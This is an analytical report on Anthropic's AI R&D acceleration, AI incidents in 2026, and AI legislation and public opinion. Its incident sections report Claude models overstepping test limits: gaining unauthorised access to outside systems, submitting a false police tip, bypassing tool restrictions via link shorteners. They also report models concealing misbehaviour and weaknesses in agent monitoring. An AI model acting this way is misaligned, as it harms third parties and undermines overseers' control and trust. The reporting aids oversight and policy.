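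METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. One measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

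Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

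The concern is legitimate because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same. But the public has to trust METR's conclusion and Anthropic's claim that each deletion was necessary. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it another reason to care about what the report contained.

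The access was still useful, because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version would reasonably have assumed a smaller number.

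METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Companies do not always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. They may have removed less in that exercise because the behaviour of a company's agents is probably a less valuable secret than the pace of its research.

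### Incidents that developers found in their own records

Developers have also had to investigate cases where their models affected real people. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the tests connected.

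Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity, but it missed some records. It discovered a fourth incident in August, while preparing files for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other case as serious, though readers have to trust both the search and Claude, which carried out much of it.

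On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around limits on paid or protected data, or used link-shortening services to avoid restrictions on one of its tools. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

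The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe anyone. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, a delay they called "unacceptable".

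Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it to leave forms alone, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The term is a useful name for the behaviour but does not explain what causes it. Before it had that explanation, the company turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such actions.

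A government test has also gone wrong. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. The institute held its own records and published its findings in August, so the public did not have to rely on the developer alone. The institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October, but neither was independent of the incident, since the institute had run the test and Anthropic had built the model.

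### Comparison with air accident investigation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation, not the airline or the manufacturer, and it can demand documents and testimony. The operator must report the accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The board publishes its evidence and what it considers the probable cause. Its job is to prevent future crashes, and people suing the airline cannot use its final report in court, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from the board.

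As of late 2026, no American agency has equivalent powers over AI accidents, and bills that would give government evaluators legal powers have not passed. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a false tip caught by a spam filter would probably not count. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies that refuse, although it is a regulator and not an independent accident investigator.

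The evidence from an AI incident can be better than the wreckage of a plane, because the developer can rerun what happened if someone notices the incident and has kept a full record. Aviation has the same problem with missing records on a smaller scale. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, investigators had no cockpit audio of the event because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over it.

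An AI agent might also tamper with the evidence. METR warns on its updates page that models are starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour, and recommends that the tools recording their activity be protected as carefully as other critical security systems. In October 2026 METR reported there that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

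In July METR proposed what outside investigators should ask after an incident, what access they would need and how they should share the results. It has since published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. But METR cannot compel a company to cooperate, and no AI developer has to open its records to outsiders the way an airline must after a crash.

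An outside investigator in the Philadelphia case would not need a mechanistic explanation of why the model invented a witness, any more than a crash investigator would need one after finding ice on the wings. Better instructions, a test kept off live websites and quicker monitoring would all make a repeat less likely.

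## Public pressure and AI legislation, 2023 to 2026

By 6 December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws on the most capable AI models, but the US Congress had not. All three laws require developers to disclose their safety practices, and the European law also requires them to test their models. None requires developers to explain how a model produces an answer. Public opinion probably helped to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, but it seems to have had much less influence on the laws' contents.

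### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and gave little thought to models that can do many different tasks. Legislators added rules for those models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, after lobbying by the European AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of the new rules with codes of conduct, but negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December.

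Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

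The documentation comes closer to an explanation than anything in the American laws. It must cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is meant to optimise. But a developer can write all of that without knowing why the trained network gives a particular answer, because the company has to account only for its own conduct, not for how the network works.

There is little evidence that voters shaped AI legislation in this period. ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI, but the EU's three largest countries argued for weaker rules, and no national election was decided by the issue.

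### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, assess whether it could cause a disaster, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would not have required them to explain how the model worked.

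In a YouGov survey for the Economic Security Project, a campaign group that backed the bill, 78% of registered voters across the United States supported it. In a survey of Californians for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 46% were against it and 28% in favour, but respondents had first read that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Neither result is a good measure of how Californians would have viewed the bill after reading a neutral description.

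Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not prescribe any test, and a developer can comply with the law by following a weak plan.

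Californians are unlikely to have changed their minds much in that year, so the second bill probably succeeded because its contents had changed. Wiener had dropped the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and Anthropic endorsed the new version. Public support may still explain why Newsom wanted to sign some AI safety bill after vetoing the first.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. Developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them from January 2027.

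### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied a version of this moratorium to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a campaign group's collection of polls, includes a May 2025 survey in which nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's defeat is the best evidence that public opinion influences AI policy, though the lopsided Senate vote exaggerates that influence. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, also voted to remove it because his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and it could no longer pass. Seventeen Republican governors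 and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, and they had their own reasons to defend the powers of states.

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again in autumn 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. In a November poll that Public Citizen cites, 57% of Americans opposed this and 19% supported it, and Congress again left the moratorium out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This let him pursue a weaker form of the unpopular policy without Congress.

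### The White House Accord

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a 23 July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. On the same day, Obernolte and colleagues introduced the first FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

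Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also describe a series of disclosures that month about models that had broken into or probed outside systems, including some belonging to the US and Australian governments.

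Trump's statements about AI changed several times. On 14 September he called warnings about it a "hoax", and on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. On 29 September he signed a safety agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had come to accept that AI needed some safeguards, but not that they should be imposed by law.

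The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

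The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The hiring deadline is also a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December may not know what standards to audit against.

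An auditor could check all four layers without learning why any model misbehaves. The Accord is therefore about control, and it lets the companies decide how much is enough.

Public concern seems to have affected the timing of the voluntary safety pact. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing pressure on the administration after the hacking incidents, five weeks before the midterm elections. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The pressure produced an announcement but no law, and the announcement may have made a law seem less urgent.

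### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. In November Amodei published a second essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

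David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that serves the regulated industry more than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

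One test of the charge is who would bear the cost. The main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they do little to keep start-ups out. The waiting period Amodei proposes would probably be most costly for the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But a rich company can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a poorer rival just above the threshold.

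A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October gives Sacks better evidence than the essay does. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. The Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model only if the model posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said this could make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. After Politico obtained the draft, Anthropic said it would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

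A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still write rules that serve its own interests. The same suspicion applies to the Accord, although Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the Accord, the companies set the standards and hire the auditors, much as steamboat owners once paid their own inspectors. A law that companies helped to write is less exposed to capture than a system they run themselves, because legislators can at least amend the law.

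### The midterms and the three bills

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Hendrix (2026) reports in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) conclude in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

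The exit poll supports a narrower conclusion because it put AI and data centres in one question, counting voters who feared higher electricity bills together with those who feared rogue agents. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, lists the cost of living, Trump's unpopularity, tariffs and the war on Iran among the other things voters were judging. Still, some winning candidates had campaigned for a halt to new data centres, and ballot measures to restrict them passed overwhelmingly. The ballot measures are firmer evidence because people were voting on the policy itself.

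Three serious bills on frontier AI followed within about a month. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

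*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. The table lists the bills alongside the earlier measures.

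| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 | Who tests or checks | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | In force | The developer | Yes |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53, California | In force | The developer, under its own plan | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer, under its own plan | No |
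| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations | Yes, and release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues describe no provision in the three bills requiring developers to explain how their models work. The bills would give the government far more control than any American law does now, and the government would rely on tests to decide when to use it.

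They also point out that none of the three overrides stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. Six months earlier, Trahan had put her name to a draft with a three-year override.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. Most bills need 60 votes in the new Senate, four more than the Democrats have. To override a veto by Trump, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. SAFE has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

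### Britain and China

In Britain, public support for AI regulation has not led to a general AI law. Britons have told pollsters for years that they want AI regulated, and most support an independent regulator. Before the 2024 election, which it won with a huge majority, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The delay has done the government little political harm, since few Britons choose a party because of its AI policy.

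China's leaders face no competitive elections, yet they regulated chatbots before the EU or any American state did. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The testing is strict, but many of the questions concern political content rather than what Western polls ask about. Rules from 2022 also require companies to publish the basic principles and main workings of the algorithms that recommend content. On paper, those rules require explanation more directly than any Western law on chatbots does.

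China continued to add rules in 2026. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists a third version of China's AI safety framework among the events of September. That same month, 20 governments and the EU adopted a joint call for control of frontier models.

A government without elections can still respond to public anger. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article caused an outcry by describing how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to break traffic laws, and the 2022 rules included protections for such workers. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to about 2,100 Chinese county governments, and officials answered more often when the writer hinted at collective protest. China is therefore a weaker control case than it looks, because its government regulated AI without elections but may still have been responding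 to public pressure.

### How far opinion moves policy

Political scientists have compared polls with later policy for decades. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found in 1983 that when American opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. They matched more often when opinion had changed a lot. But policy could follow opinion because politicians respond to voters, because politicians persuade voters, or because the same events change both opinion and policy.

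In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed US policy changes and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect after accounting for those of affluent people and organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten, so the study offered little evidence about whose preferences prevail when they differ. A less disputed finding is that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, a level of support common in AI polls, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

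The study also suggests why public opinion was more effective against the moratorium than it has been in favour of regulation. Most proposals in Washington fail whatever the public thinks, so it is easier for a majority to stop a proposal than to get a new law passed.

Public opinion matters more when people care enough about an issue to vote on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that officials and organised interests mostly decide issues the public ranks low. Respondents to their June 2025 survey in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they tested which messages might do it.

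In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst overall. The method measures only which messages people prefer, so it cannot show whether any message would make someone sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. The test also took place before AI agents had attacked anyone's systems, and fears about loss of control may carry more weight now.

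The laws passed in 2026 fit these results fairly well. Lau and colleagues report that in September alone, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centres' energy and water use, and one that stops employers from leaving dismissals to AI alone. People can picture harm to children, local power supplies and jobs. California did much less that month about the most capable models, setting up systems to certify evaluators and register auditors.

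For frontier AI, security incidents explain the timing better than public opinion does. Majorities had wanted regulation since at least 2023, but the kill switch bill came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Accord came after a month of disclosures. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff emphasises developers' loss of control over agents and warnings from experts and executives. Incidents cannot explain everything, since Trahan and Obernolte had already published their draft in June. An incident may also matter to politicians partly because they expect voters to react to it, as Congress did after the *Moselle* exploded.

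Company strategy explains much of the content of AI laws. California and New York dropped provisions that leading developers had fought, and passed laws those developers could accept. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that congressional committees have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s, and that lobbyists often influence or even write bills. An overworked aide can learn from a poll that voters want something done about AI, but has to look elsewhere for a definition of a dangerous model, which a lobbyist can supply.

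Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, started that year with more than $100 million, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. One election is not enough to judge the effect of this spending. Several critics of the industry won despite it, though a strong national swing favored them.

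Competition with China is the main argument against regulation in Washington, and it helps explain why Trump has resisted laws that many of his voters want. Voters seem less persuaded by it. In a 2024 survey that Public Citizen cites, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned that survey and at least four others in the collection. Such polls can add to the pressure for regulation when legislators who want to act quote them, although legislators who don't can point out who paid for them.

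Overall, the evidence suggests that public opinion has made some policies too politically risky to pass and has made politicians want to be seen to act. Incidents have determined when they acted, and companies and experts have influenced what they did more than voters have. This interpretation is reasonable but uncertain, because it rests on about a dozen decisions in three years, many of which have several plausible causes.

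### Whether governments should follow opinion

The democratic argument for following public opinion is unusually strong for frontier AI. If a model causes a disaster, it will hurt people who never used it and had no say in its release. The people who know most about the models mostly work for companies that profit from them. These experts also disagree with one another, so it is hard to see why their judgement about acceptable risk should outrank everyone else's.

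Opponents reply that frightened people demand bad rules. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how a vivid story can spread until a small danger seems large, and politicians then spend heavily on it. Trippenbach and colleagues found something like the start of this process with AI, as online searches about regulating it stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Those deaths were a real reason for concern, but rules that prevent more of them may do nothing about a model that can break into a company's network. A popular law can also do harm, as the steamboat act of 1838 probably did when it made crews open the safety valve at docks.

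This argument is a good one against letting polls design the rules, but it is much weaker against the public's main demand, that someone other than the developer be able to stop a dangerous model. Majorities held that view before the incidents of 2026, so it does not depend on any particular scare. Voters do not need to understand neural networks to hold it, just as steamboat passengers in 1852 did not need to understand boilers before Congress let inspectors refuse a certificate. Voters can reasonably decide who should have the power to stop a model and leave the choice of tests to people who know how to run them. So far in the United States, only the companies themselves have that power under the Accord.
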